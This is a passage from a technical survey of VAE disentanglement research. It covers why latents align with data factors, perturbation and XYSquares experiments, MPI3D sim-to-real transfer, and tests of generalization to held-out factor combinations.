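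Rotating the latents changes c₁ and c₂ but not the area of the parallelogram they span. That area is |c₁|·|c₂|·sin θ, where θ is the angle between c₁ and c₂, so the product of the lengths is smallest when θ is 90 degrees. The loss is therefore lowest when different latents change the image in directions at right angles to each other.

Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with two latents and three outputs, where c₁ = (4, −3, 5) and c₂ = (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths are 50 and 3, so with σ₁σ₂ = 1 the smallest possible extra error is 2√(50 · 3), or 24.5. After a 45-degree rotation the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error is 52.4. That is more than twice as high, although the rotated model can draw exactly the same outputs. (Even the first version isn't quite optimal, because c₁ and c₂ are not exactly at right angles. The best rotation would reach 2√134, or 23.2.)

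Principal component analysis (PCA) also looks for directions at right angles to each other, ordered from most to least variation in the data. PCA does this once for the whole dataset, with straight axes, while a VAE does something similar around each image, so its axes can bend. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) conceded that right angles alone don't fully determine the alignment, then proved that the latents of a simplified linear VAE line up exactly with the principal components.

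For nonlinear VAEs the link is looser. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives an exact condition for the best bell curve around an image:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

Here Σ is the covariance of the encoder's noise, σ² is the decoder's variance for each pixel, J is the matrix with columns cᵢ, x − d(z) is the reconstruction error, and H describes the decoder's curvature. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the products cᵢ·cⱼ, which are zero when the two columns are at right angles. A diagonal Σ can satisfy the condition only if the off-diagonal entries of the two terms on the right-hand side sum to zero on average over the noise. The entries of each term don't have to be zero separately, so the condition encourages right angles without guaranteeing them. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) contains a similar theorem and treats the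 result as a drawback, because it severely restricts the decoders a VAE can learn.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the encoder's noise stretch diagonally. With this change, the score of a β-VAE trained on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on a variant of MIG. An ordinary autoencoder, which has no noise and so no preferred rotation, scored 0.09.

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) ran a similar test with an even more flexible encoder and ten seeds. MIG fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on Shapes3D. The flexible encoder can match the reference p(z) more closely, so the scores should have risen if making the latents independent were enough to disentangle them.

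### Why the axes match the factors

Principal components depend on pixel values and don't have to correspond to anything a person would name, but in Shapes3D they mostly do. The wall and the floor cover different pixels, so changes in wall hue and floor hue are exactly at right angles in pixel space.

The factors also differ in how much they change the image. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, measured the mean squared pixel difference between images that differ in only one factor. In Shapes3D it was 0.112 for wall hue, 0.109 for floor hue, 0.042 for object hue, 0.021 for shape, 0.018 for size and 0.012 for orientation. In dSprites it was about 0.058 and 0.056 for the two positions, 0.025 for size, 0.021 for shape and 0.017 for orientation. Earlier researchers had seen a VAE learn the dSprites factors in this same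 order as they let its latents carry more information.

Unequal lengths matter because equal lengths don't determine the rotation. If c₁ and c₂ are at right angles and equally long, turning them by 45 degrees gives another pair with the same lengths and the same angle. The average lengths are nearly equal for wall hue and floor hue, and for the two positions in dSprites, so the theory gives a weaker reason for a VAE to separate these pairs. But the same axes have to work for many images, including ones where the two lengths differ.

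### A faint pattern that favours mixed latents

If VAEs disentangle well because the principal components match the factors, then spoiling the match should lower their scores even when the factors stay the same. Zietlow and colleagues tested this on dSprites and Shapes3D. Depending on the random seed, a β-VAE can learn well-separated or mixed latents and still reconstruct the images. They planned to alter the images until the mixed latents gave the lower loss.

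They trained a β-VAE many times and kept the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. (For Shapes3D, four runs of each kind worked better than one.) They froze the encoders and went on feeding them the original images, so the latents didn't change. A new network took an image's factor values and produced a pattern to add to that image, and the decoders learned to reconstruct the altered image from the old latents. The researchers trained the pattern network to minimise this difference:

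error of the entangled model − error of the disentangled model

The resulting pattern is easy to reconstruct from the mixed latents but hard from the separate ones. The network also reduces all the factor values to a single number before generating the pattern, so the pattern varies along one direction that mixes the factors.

With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no pixel changes by more than about 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. Each altered image keeps its labels, and every combination of factors still occurs once. This differs from the construction in the impossibility theorem, which keeps the images and changes the factors.

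Zietlow and colleagues then trained new models on the altered images, with ten seeds per method and as many latents as factors. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum strength instead of the pattern. The table shows the mean MIG.

| Method | dSprites: original | pattern | noise | Shapes3D: original | pattern | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
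| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the pattern lowered the β-VAE's disentanglement score from 0.60 to 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder, while noise of the same strength did not lower it. PCL (permutation contrastive learning), which is not a VAE and learns by classification from sequences of images, scored 0.44 on the original images and 0.47 on the altered ones, so the altered images still contain the factors in a form that a method can recover.

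PCL has an advantage over most of the others because it uses the order of the images in time. SlowVAE, a VAE that favours latents that rarely change from one frame to the next, also uses this order, but its score still fell from 0.53 to 0.13. In theory, the extra information is enough for SlowVAE to identify the factors, but in practice it apparently still relied on the convenient structure of the images.

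dSprites gives weaker evidence, because noise alone lowered several scores. For the β-VAE, noise accounts for 0.09 of the 0.16 drop. FactorVAE even did worse with noise than with the pattern, so its drop says nothing about the pattern in particular. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ little from each other, so noise can hide the less important factors, such as orientation. The best evidence on this dataset comes from SlowVAE, which scored 0.27 with the pattern and 0.37 with noise, against 0.39 originally.

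The size of the drop also depends on the score used. The β-VAE's DCI score on Shapes3D fell only from 0.73 to 0.43, and noise alone lowered it to 0.56. For the other three VAEs on Shapes3D, though, the pattern still lowered DCI much more than the noise did.

Retuning the methods restored little of the lost disentanglement. A much stronger penalty brought back some of the MIG on Shapes3D, but mostly once the models had begun to switch off latents. The researchers discarded runs with fewer active latents than factors, since those runs can't recover every factor.

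The Shapes3D result is strong evidence that the structure of the images causes the high scores. It can't show how often real data would prevent a VAE from disentangling the factors, because Zietlow and colleagues needed the true factors and a set of trained models to design the pattern.

### XYSquares and perceived distance

Michlo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler, hand-designed dataset. Their explanation also starts from the encoder's noise. When the bell curves of two images overlap, the decoder sometimes draws the wrong image. These mistakes add the least reconstruction error when the two images look alike, so training moves images with small pixel differences close together. Michlo and colleagues call the reconstruction error between two images the *perceived distance*.

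On dSprites and Shapes3D, the perceived distance tends to grow with the distance between factor values. When an 8 × 8 square moves one pixel to the right, it uncovers a column of 8 pixels and covers a new one, so 16 pixels change. Each further pixel of movement adds 16 to the count until it reaches 128 at eight pixels. The old and new squares then no longer overlap, so moving the square farther doesn't change the count.

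XYSquares contains only such long moves. Each 64 × 64 pixel image shows a red, a green and a blue square of 8 × 8 pixels, whose positions are always multiples of 8 pixels. Each square has 8 horizontal and 8 vertical positions, so there are six factors with 8 values each, and 8⁶ = 262,144 images. The squares can't hide each other, because each has its own colour channel.

Each image consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, and moving one square always changes 128 of them from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The mean squared error between the two images is therefore 128/12,288, or 0.0104, which is the constant distance that Michlo and colleagues report for every factor. The error is the same whether the square moves to the next cell or to the far corner, although a person can easily see the difference.

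The pixel error is also the same for a diagonal move. Randomly shuffling the square's 64 cells would leave every distance unchanged, so the pixel error contains no information about the order of the positions or their split into horizontal and vertical. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) supports this reasoning with a simplified VAE that has one fixed image per class and the best possible decoder. In that model, the images affect the loss only through the squared differences between pairs, so if all those differences are equal, the loss can't favour one set of neighbours over another.

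Michlo and colleagues trained a β-VAE and an Ada-GVAE on XYSquares, trying 16 combinations of β and number of latents for each. Ada-GVAE is a weakly supervised VAE that learns from pairs of images that share some factors. Even with their best settings, both methods did far worse than on the standard datasets. Ada-GVAE's failure is more surprising, because pairs are supposed to supply the information that single images lack.

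The researchers' next experiment largely rules out the explanation that small squares on a black background are just hard to learn. They kept the squares, the 8 positions per axis and the number of images, but reduced the spacing between positions from 8 pixels to 1. At a spacing of 4, one step changes 64 pixels and any longer move along the axis changes 128. At a spacing of 1, moves of one to seven steps change 16, 32, 48, 64, 80, 96 and 112 pixels, so the pixel error gives the full order of the positions. Over five runs per setting, the scores of both methods improved as the spacing shrank.

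At a spacing of 7, a move of one step changes 112 pixels and any longer move changes 128. This difference is enough to put the positions in order, but the models still had trouble. Michlo and colleagues suggest that the random noise seldom produces the comparisons between neighbouring positions that would reveal the order.

They also raised the scores of both methods considerably without changing the original images, by adding a second error term that compares blurred copies of the image and its reconstruction. The blur averages over a window of 63 × 63 pixels, so each small square becomes a patch wide enough to overlap with the patch from any other position. Nearby positions then give smaller errors than distant ones. However, the researchers could choose this error term because they knew that the factors were positions. Someone with unlabelled data of an unknown kind wouldn't know which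 error to choose.

Michlo and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They note that two dSprites images that differ in one factor are closer, on average, than two random images, and they take this as further evidence that the factors suit the loss. But random images usually differ in several factors at once, so they would be further apart in almost any dataset. In XYSquares, the average distance is 0.0104 for images that differ in one factor and 0.0308 for random pairs, yet VAEs still fail to disentangle the factors.

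Perceived distance explains which images end up as neighbours, but it can't explain why the axes point along the factors, because rotating the latents doesn't change any distance between them. That still requires the account of Rolínek and colleagues.

### Is the match an accident?

Michlo and colleagues conclude that disentanglement in VAEs is "largely accidental". Zietlow and colleagues are more careful and leave open whether real-world data reliably have the same helpful structure. "Accidental" seems fair for the benchmarks, because researchers probably chose the diagonal noise for convenience, and the dataset makers didn't choose factors to suit a pixel error.

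Simon and colleagues argue that the match is not a coincidence, because changing the data in a direction of its own is part of what makes something a factor. They prove that factors are identifiable, up to their order and scale, if their effects are at right angles everywhere and every combination of values can occur, even if the factors are not independent. The proof also requires smoothness and a technical condition on how the directions turn. In 720 normalizing flows trained on small artificial datasets, a penalty that favours right angles greatly improved the recovery of the factors, and it worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones.

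This reply excludes the inconvenient cases by definition. The positions in XYSquares are factors by any ordinary standard, but they jump from cell to cell, so a theorem about smooth changes doesn't apply to them. In the altered Shapes3D, the added pattern changes with several factors at once, so their effects are no longer at right angles. The labels are as meaningful as before, and a user may still want to know the wall's hue. Simon and colleagues themselves write that VAEs typically succeed on synthetic data and fail in more complex settings.

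Even dSprites doesn't fully meet the ideal conditions. Allen shows that full disentanglement, in the sense of independent factors along separate latents, also requires that the strength of one factor's effect not depend on the others. But moving an 8 × 8 pixel square by one pixel changes 16 pixels, while moving a 16 × 16 square by the same distance changes 32, so the effect of position depends on size.

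For natural images, the most direct test so far uses colour. Differences in colour between natural scenes lie along three main uncorrelated directions: brightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. If VAEs follow principal components, each direction should appear as a separate latent. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang et al., 2026) trained models with only three latent channels on natural photographs and found nearly this arrangement, with one channel for brightness and two for the opposed colours.

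An ordinary autoencoder did the same, which the theory doesn't predict, so something besides the encoder's noise must have helped. In the larger VAEs inside image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which have between 4 and 32 channels, several channels share the colour information instead. Santamaria and colleagues could still recover the three directions by applying PCA to the channels' effects on colour, but large changes along the channels also altered edges and textures. These VAEs use a β of around one millionth, so the noise is weak and the result isn't a clean test of the theory.

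Portraits also have some of the structure. When Galperin and Köthe added their right-angle penalty to flows trained on CelebA, some of the latents that reappeared under new seeds were recognisable, such as head pose and eye gaze. Galperin and Köthe then shuffled the pixels of every portrait in the same way and trained again. The flows found the same features, so these come from the data and the penalty and don't depend on the network treating neighbouring pixels alike.

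Such axes may not be the ones a user wants. Kalinin, who writes about VAEs for microscope images, warns that alignment with the latent axes doesn't by itself separate physical factors. For example, on the portraits, the flows with the most repeatable latents scored 0.72 on a measure of how well the latents separate labelled attributes of the faces. The best VAE also scored 0.72 with only about 16 repeatable latents, and flows with a weaker penalty scored 1.00.

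## MPI3D: one scene as simple rendering, realistic rendering and photograph

Portraits differ from dSprites images in both their factors and their look. If a method does worse on portraits, we can't tell from the scores whether the cause is the camera or the richer content. Gondal and colleagues built MPI3D to separate these causes. They photographed a small scene that they fully controlled, then rendered it in two styles, so every photograph has a simple and a realistic rendering with the same labels.

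### The box and its renderings

The scene is inside a frame covered with black sheets to keep out stray light, and three lamps light it fairly evenly. In the middle, a robot arm with two joints holds a 3D-printed object. A rotating table below it provides the background colour, and three cameras take pictures from different heights.

The objects are cylinders, hexagonal prisms, cubes, spheres, pyramids and cones in several colours, about 65 or 45 mm across. Each joint of the arm turns through 180 degrees. The researchers took 1,036,800 photographs to cover every combination of the seven factors.

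Gondal and colleagues made the realistic renderings from the design files they had used to build the stage and print the objects. They adjusted the surfaces and camera positions by hand until the renderings matched reference photographs. At full resolution, only small details distinguish the renderings from the photographs, such as a crack in the floor that the renderings lack. The simple renderings use a faster program and a deliberately simplified model of the scene.

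A researcher can train a model on MPI3D's renderings and test it on photographs of the same objects in the same positions. Any change in the score comes from how the images look, whereas moving from dSprites to Shapes3D also changes the factors of variation.

### Transferring a model or a choice of settings

Renderings can help with photographs in two ways. A researcher can transfer the representation by training an encoder on renderings and running it on photographs. Or they can transfer only the choice of method and settings, by finding which ones score best on renderings, where labels come automatically, and using them to train a new model on unlabelled photographs.

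To test both, Gondal and colleagues trained the six methods from the study of 12,000 models on each of the three versions of MPI3D. They used five penalty strengths and three random seeds for each method, which gave 6 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 models.

The representations transferred poorly from either kind of rendering to photographs, with all six methods getting clearly lower MIG scores than when they were trained and tested on the same version. FactorVAE models trained on the simple renderings could not reconstruct the photographs at all. Those trained on the realistic renderings almost always got the background colour, camera height and arm position right, but often drew the wrong object. This fits the earlier explanation of what VAEs learn first, because the arm and background cover many more pixels than the differences between two small objects.

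The choice of settings transferred much better. As in the 2019 study, the researchers compared models that had the chosen settings with models that had random settings, but here they chose the settings on renderings and trained both sets of models on photographs. The chosen settings did better 72% of the time when chosen on the realistic renderings and 78% of the time when chosen on the simple ones.

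The simple renderings did better, which is odd because they look less like photographs and were worse for transferring representations. Perhaps good and bad settings are easier to tell apart on images without complicated shadows and reflections. But the difference could easily be chance. Each version has only 30 combinations of method and strength, and choosing by six scores gives at most six of them. If five of the six choices were equally good for both kinds of rendering, and the sixth beat random models 96% of the time for one and 60% for the other, the averages would differ by six points, which is the whole difference. Seeds also affect the scores so much that, with three runs per setting, the wrong setting could easily come out on top.

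The evidence that choices transfer at all is stronger. For at least three of the scores, settings that ranked high on one version of MPI3D also tended to rank high on the others.

This is more hopeful than the 2019 study, where settings chosen on one dataset beat a random model on another only 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% if a different score was also used. Those datasets had different factors, and a penalty that suits one set of factors may switch off the latents needed for another. All three versions of MPI3D have the same factors, and the relative effects of those factors on the pixels are probably similar, so a penalty that suits one version should roughly suit the others.

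The percentages are not strictly comparable. In the 2019 study, keeping the same dataset and changing only the score gave just 62.6%, and it would be strange if moving from renderings to photographs were easier than staying on the same dataset. The random models may have been easier to beat on MPI3D, for example because more of the settings were bad.

### Retraining on photographs in the 2019 challenge

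A competition then tested on a larger scale how well methods transfer. Under the rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019 : Disentanglement Challenge* page, teams developed their methods on the simple renderings in the first stage. The organisers retrained every submission on the realistic renderings for a public ranking and on photographs for the final ranking.

Seitzer came second in that stage (*NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge*, 2020). Seitzer trained a β-VAE on image features from a network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs, rather than on the images themselves. For the second stage, Seitzer, Foltyn and Kemeth (*NeurIPS 2019 Disentanglement Challenge*, 2020) first trained this network to predict the factors from labelled renderings of both kinds, then trained the β-VAE on the network's features of the unlabelled photographs.

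| Entry | Images for the β-VAE | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | realistic renderings | 0.848 | 0.536 | 0.347 |
| Stage 1 | photographs | 0.792 | 0.527 | 0.292 |
| Stage 2, with labelled renderings | photographs | 0.992 | 0.809 | 0.297 |
| Stage 2, with labelled renderings | photographs of harder objects | 0.893 | 0.589 | 0.268 |

In the first two rows, the method does almost as well on photographs as on renderings, provided that it can train on the photographs. Using the labelled renderings raised DCI on photographs from 0.527 to 0.809, so labels that a simulation generates automatically can help with unlabelled real images. MIG hardly changed, possibly because several of the model's 16 latents encoded the same one of the seven factors, which MIG penalises and DCI doesn't.

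On the harder objects, much of the gain in DCI disappeared. Seitzer and colleagues suspect that the labelled renderings didn't include objects of those types. The winning entry in AIcrowd's final table had a lower FactorVAE score than theirs (0.658) but a higher DCI (0.621) and MIG (0.392). These figures are all from teams' best submissions, and Seitzer and colleagues warn that the choice of random seed can change such results a lot.

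### A robot finger and a cube

Gondal and colleagues judged a transferred representation by whether its latents still followed separate factors, but for a robot it may matter more whether they still encode where things are. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a million rendered images of a robot finger and a cube, plus 1,809 labelled photographs of the real equipment. The seven factors are the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour.

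These factors are not independent. The finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so only about 1.52 billion of the 2.9 billion combinations are possible. The finger can also hide part of the cube. No model captured all the factors with the small network from the 2019 study, so the researchers designed a much deeper network.

They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs of images that differ in one factor. The models trained on single images learned latents that mix factors. Of the models trained on pairs, 29% scored above 0.99 on DCI, so dependent factors and a more complicated scene don't rule out disentanglement when a method has paired images. Among these models, those with lower training loss also tended to be better disentangled, so a user can choose among them without labels.

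Next, Dittadi and colleagues trained small predictors to read the factors from the latents of rendered images. In one test, they changed the cube's colour to one that was in the encoder's training data but not the predictors'. The predictors made smaller errors on latents from better disentangled models, especially when the predictors were decision trees, which use one latent at a time.

This advantage almost disappeared on photographs. Disentanglement describes how an encoder arranges images like those it was trained on. If the lighting in a photograph makes the encoder encode the cube's position incorrectly, having a separate latent for position doesn't help the predictor.

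Adding random noise to the training images helped much more. Models trained with noise, but never on photographs, located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its 22 cm range on each axis, or about 1.1 cm. Errors for other factors varied widely. The researchers had shaped part of the noise by eye to resemble the lighting in the real images, so they used some knowledge of the photographs.

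This partly revises the discouraging result from MPI3D. A representation can carry useful information from renderings to photographs, but its disentanglement score is a weak predictor of whether it will.

### From dSprites to household objects

Both robot datasets come with renderings made to match the photographs, but most users don't have such renderings. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, therefore tried starting from ordinary benchmarks. They trained 20 VAEs on each synthetic dataset, using pairs of images that differ in one factor, and then fine-tuned them on unlabelled images from the target dataset.

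One target was Coil100, which has photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The researchers digitally added rotations and size changes. Another was RGB-D Objects, which has video frames of household objects with clutter and varied backgrounds.

They also proposed a new score, OMES, which uses the same kind of pairs. Take many pairs of images that differ only in size, and compare a latent's value in the first image of each pair with its value in the second. A latent that ignores size has the same value in both, so the correlation r across pairs is 1. If the latent follows size, the correlation is low. The strength of the link between latent h and factor j is

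S(h, j) = 1 − |r|

In a perfectly disentangled model, each row and each column of S has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For each factor, OMES measures how close the rows and columns come to this ideal and combines the two results. The row part penalises latents that mix factors, and the column part penalises factors spread over several latents. OMES doesn't need the trained predictor that DCI uses or the bins that MIG uses.

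As defined in the paper, though, OMES gives fairly high scores to factors that a model misses. Suppose a dataset has six factors and a model has five active latents, each of which follows a different factor perfectly. For the sixth factor, every row differs from the ideal in two of six places and scores 0.67, while the column differs in one of five and scores 0.80. With equal weights, this factor scores 0.73 even though the model ignores it completely. OMES therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of how well the latents predict each factor.

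The table shows the average accuracy of predicting the factors from all the latents, and the MIG. Accuracies in different rows aren't comparable, because the targets have different factors.

| Trained on | Moved to | Accuracy before → after fine-tuning | MIG before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | coloured dSprites | 68.1% → 71.3% | 0.340 → 0.343 |
| Coloured dSprites | the same with background noise | 20.7% → 42.4% | 0.018 → 0.028 |
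| Coloured dSprites | Coil100 | 24.5% → 34.9% | 0.041 → 0.063 |
| Coloured dSprites | RGB-D Objects | 50.1% → 51.4% | 0.018 → 0.014 |

Dapueto and colleagues conclude that disentanglement transfers well between synthetic datasets with the same factors and less well to real images. The second row doesn't fit that conclusion, because background noise left the MIG about as low as real photographs did, even though the factors stayed the same. How much the pixels change may matter more than whether the new images come from a camera or a program.

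Some factors transferred to Coil100 better than others. The classifier identified an object's size 38.6% of the time from all the latents and 33.2% from the best single latent, so one latent held most of the information about size. It identified the object itself 23.3% of the time from all the latents and 13.4% from the best one. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy for object identity from all the latents to 44.2% but barely changed it from the best one, so whatever the model learned about the new objects was spread over several latents. Accuracy on the turntable angle stayed at chance, as expected, because nothing in dSprites rotates in three dimensions.

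Fine-tuning never lowered average accuracy with all the latents, but the last row shows a small drop in MIG, contrary to the researchers' claim that fine-tuning never does harm. Starting from real images didn't help, as models transferred to RGB-D Objects from Coil100 did about as well as those transferred from coloured dSprites.

### From dSprites to cells

In a follow-up, *Disentangled representations of microscopy images*, Dapueto, Pastore and colleagues (2025) used data collected for purposes other than disentanglement research. They added textures to dSprites, trained VAEs on it, and fine-tuned them on four sets of microscope images. They compared VAEs given raw images with VAEs given features from DINO, a large network trained on ordinary photographs without labels. The table gives a neural network's accuracy in classifying the type of cell or organism.

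| Images | VAE on raw images | VAE on DINO features | DINO features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton, lensless microscope | 75.5% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Plankton, WHOI15 | 49.3% | 63.2% | 97.2% |
| Yeast vacuoles | 62.8% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Human cervical cells | 55.7% | 73.0% | 95.0% |

The pretrained features helped on every dataset, as they had in the 2019 challenge. But the VAE compresses 768 numbers into 10 latents, and the last column shows the resulting loss of accuracy. On the WHOI15 plankton, accuracy drops by 34 percentage points, a large loss in exchange for latents that a biologist can interpret.

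It's also uncertain whether the latents are disentangled on the microscope images, which have no factor labels. The researchers instead measured disentanglement on the synthetic images again after fine-tuning. MIG fell from 0.40 to between 0.31 and 0.38 with DINO features, and from 0.42 to between 0.12 and 0.32 with raw images. The feature-based models therefore forgot less of what they had learned from the synthetic images, but their latents may not have the same meaning for plankton.

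There is some direct evidence for the lensless plankton. The latent that followed size in the synthetic images correlated at −0.91 with the organism's measured area. (The sign doesn't matter, since a latent can either rise or fall as the property increases.) The colour latent correlated at −0.72 with the average amount of red, and the link for shape was weaker. Size, the simplest of these properties, again transferred best.

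### A method that works only in the simulation

Results on MPI3D suggest that a method chosen using renderings will usually be a good choice for photographs. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports a clear exception. The apparatus is a tunnel in which coloured light passes through two rotating polarising filters to a camera and several sensors. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters.

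They tested methods for causal representation learning, which try to recover both the factors and how they influence each other. The methods use additional information, such as data in which the experimenter has shifted one factor. As in MPI3D, the researchers made a simulated copy of the images, here with a small neural network that computes an image from the five inputs.

One method, contrastive causal representation learning, recovered the factors well from the simulated images, with an average correlation of 0.891 between its latents and the true values, but the correlation was only 0.285 on real images. The researchers trained the method separately on each version, so the poor result wasn't caused by testing an encoder on unfamiliar images. The main difference is that the simulation always produces the same image from the same inputs, while the real lamp flickers and the sensors are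 noisy. The proof behind the method mostly assumes images without such noise.

The simulated copy is also useful when a method fails on both versions. CITRIS, which learns from sequences, did almost as badly on the simulated data as on the real data, so camera noise can't fully explain the failure. A third method found the colours but not the filter angles, again with little difference between the versions. An ordinary network trained with labels could predict all five factors from the images, so the images do contain the missing information.

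Gamella and colleagues argue that such a test is informative mainly when a method fails it. A method that fails with one lamp and two filters will probably struggle with a street scene, but passing the test doesn't guarantee that it will work there. Researchers also use the tunnel to study distribution shift. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) trains a classifier on two settings of the apparatus and tests it on a third.

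### How real the photographs are

MPI3D's photographs contain real sensor noise, reflections and a crack in the floor, but almost everything else about them is as artificial as dSprites. Each image shows one object under constant light, with one background colour. The robot arm makes the factors independent, just as a program would, because every combination of factors occurs exactly once. Gondal and colleagues planned later recordings with more complicated shapes and with factors that depend on each other.

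A later version has more complicated objects. *L-VAE* (2025) describes it as about 460,000 images of four real-world objects on the robot arm, still with seven factors. Other recent results under the name MPI3D, such as the label-efficiency comparison by Chi and colleagues, don't involve photographs.

Outside a controlled setup like MPI3D's, nobody can list all the factors. Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen (2021), in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, note that no list of attributes such as age, gender and hair colour fully describes a face. The attributes are also correlated, as grey hair is with age. Their method labels a few attributes of interest and puts everything else into a shared remainder, which it does not try to disentangle.

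## Testing models on factor combinations and values they have not seen

With MPI3D, researchers can keep the factors the same and change how the images look. A full grid also lets them do the opposite, keeping the look the same and testing the model on factor values or combinations that they left out of training. The held-out images come from the same program as the rest, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to a new camera or drawing style.

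### Three ways to leave cells out

dSprites has three shapes and six sizes, which gives 18 cells of 40,960 images each. The letters in the table mark the cells that a researcher might leave out for three different tests.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | | I | | | I, E | E |
| Ellipse | | I | | | I, E | E |
| Square | | I | | | C, I, E | C, E |

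C stands for composition. The training set includes small squares and large hearts but no large squares, so the model has to combine a known shape with a known size. I stands for interpolation. The training set leaves out sizes 2 and 5, and the model has to generalize to them from the sizes on either side. E stands for extrapolation, where the test shapes are larger than any in training. Shapes have no natural order, so only size can have values between or beyond those in training.

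In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) ran all three tests on more than 2,000 models. Their splits affect several factors at once and leave about 30% of the images for training. For extrapolation on dSprites, they dropped the two largest sizes, the last 8 of the 40 angles and the last 7 of the 32 positions along each axis. That leaves 4/6 × 32/40 × 25/32 × 25/32, or 32.6%, of the images.

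Their composition test is also harder than the one in the grid above. The training set contains only dSprites images whose angle is among the first four values or whose x or y position is among the first three. Every value occurs in training, but shapes in the middle of the frame appear at only 4 of the 40 angles.

They compared 17 approaches. Ten are networks that learn to predict the factor values from labelled images, and three more do the same after learning to classify ordinary photographs. The other four are β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL, which learn latents from single images, pairs or sequences. For these four, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the factor values from the latents.

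The measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the factor's variance. It is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for a worse one. The table shows the median R² of the 17 approaches, calculated from the scores that Schott and colleagues list. In the "random" column, the training images are a random sample of the whole grid.

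| Dataset | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| dSprites, angles within a quarter turn | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Shapes3D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| CelebGlow | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| MPI3D, photographs | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| MPI3D, simple rendering | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The researchers made CelebGlow, a dataset of 216,000 artificial faces, by taking 1,000 random faces from an image generator and changing the smile, hair colour and age of each in six steps. The labels are based on steps inside the generator, so a step in age may also change the hair colour.

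Models scored about the same on MPI3D's photographs as on its simple renderings, so realism doesn't explain why the dataset is hard. Schott and colleagues suspect it is hard because the objects rotate in three dimensions and hide parts of themselves. Shapes3D is easier because the floor, wall and object are always in roughly the same place, so a network can read the wall's colour from one fixed spot, whatever the floor looks like.

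Some of the low scores come from test items whose correct labels can't be inferred from the training data. MPI3D numbers its object colours arbitrarily, so a network can't infer the number of the sixth colour without having seen it in training. The hues in Shapes3D follow the colour circle, so the two held-out hues at the end of the range are next to the first one. A low number is therefore a reasonable prediction for them, but it produces a large error. The composition tests avoid this problem because every value occurs in training, but scores on MPI3D are still very low.

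A network can perform much better when its design suits the dataset. CoordConv, which receives the coordinates of each pixel as extra input, scored 0.99 for composition on dSprites with the quarter-turn limit, while an ordinary convolutional network scored 0.53. But on the MPI3D photographs, CoordConv scored 0.28 and the ordinary network scored 0.35.

### Which factors the models get wrong

Those scores combine factors with familiar values and factors with new ones. Schott and colleagues therefore selected test images in which only one factor was outside its training range, such as a heart larger than any seen in training but in a familiar position. The models mostly still predicted the position correctly, and were nearly as accurate as after training on a random sample, though their accuracy varied more. The errors were mainly in the predicted size. On Shapes3D, the models also predicted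 the new factor well when its value lay between values seen in training.

When a value was outside the training range, the models' predictions were nearly always closer to the training average than the true value was. For example, a model trained on sizes 1 to 4, with an average of 2.5, might predict 4 for a shape of size 6, which is 1.5 from the average instead of 3.5. Different networks also made similar mistakes, so averaging their predictions would probably not help much.

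This is better for a user than a model that fails completely on anything new. But the model still returns a plausible number for the factor it gets wrong, and the user can't tell from that number that the input was unusual.

### Do disentangled models recombine factors better?

One of the main arguments for disentanglement was that if one latent encodes shape and another encodes position, a model should be able to handle a known shape in a new place. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D, then having them reconstruct images of factor combinations missing from the training data.

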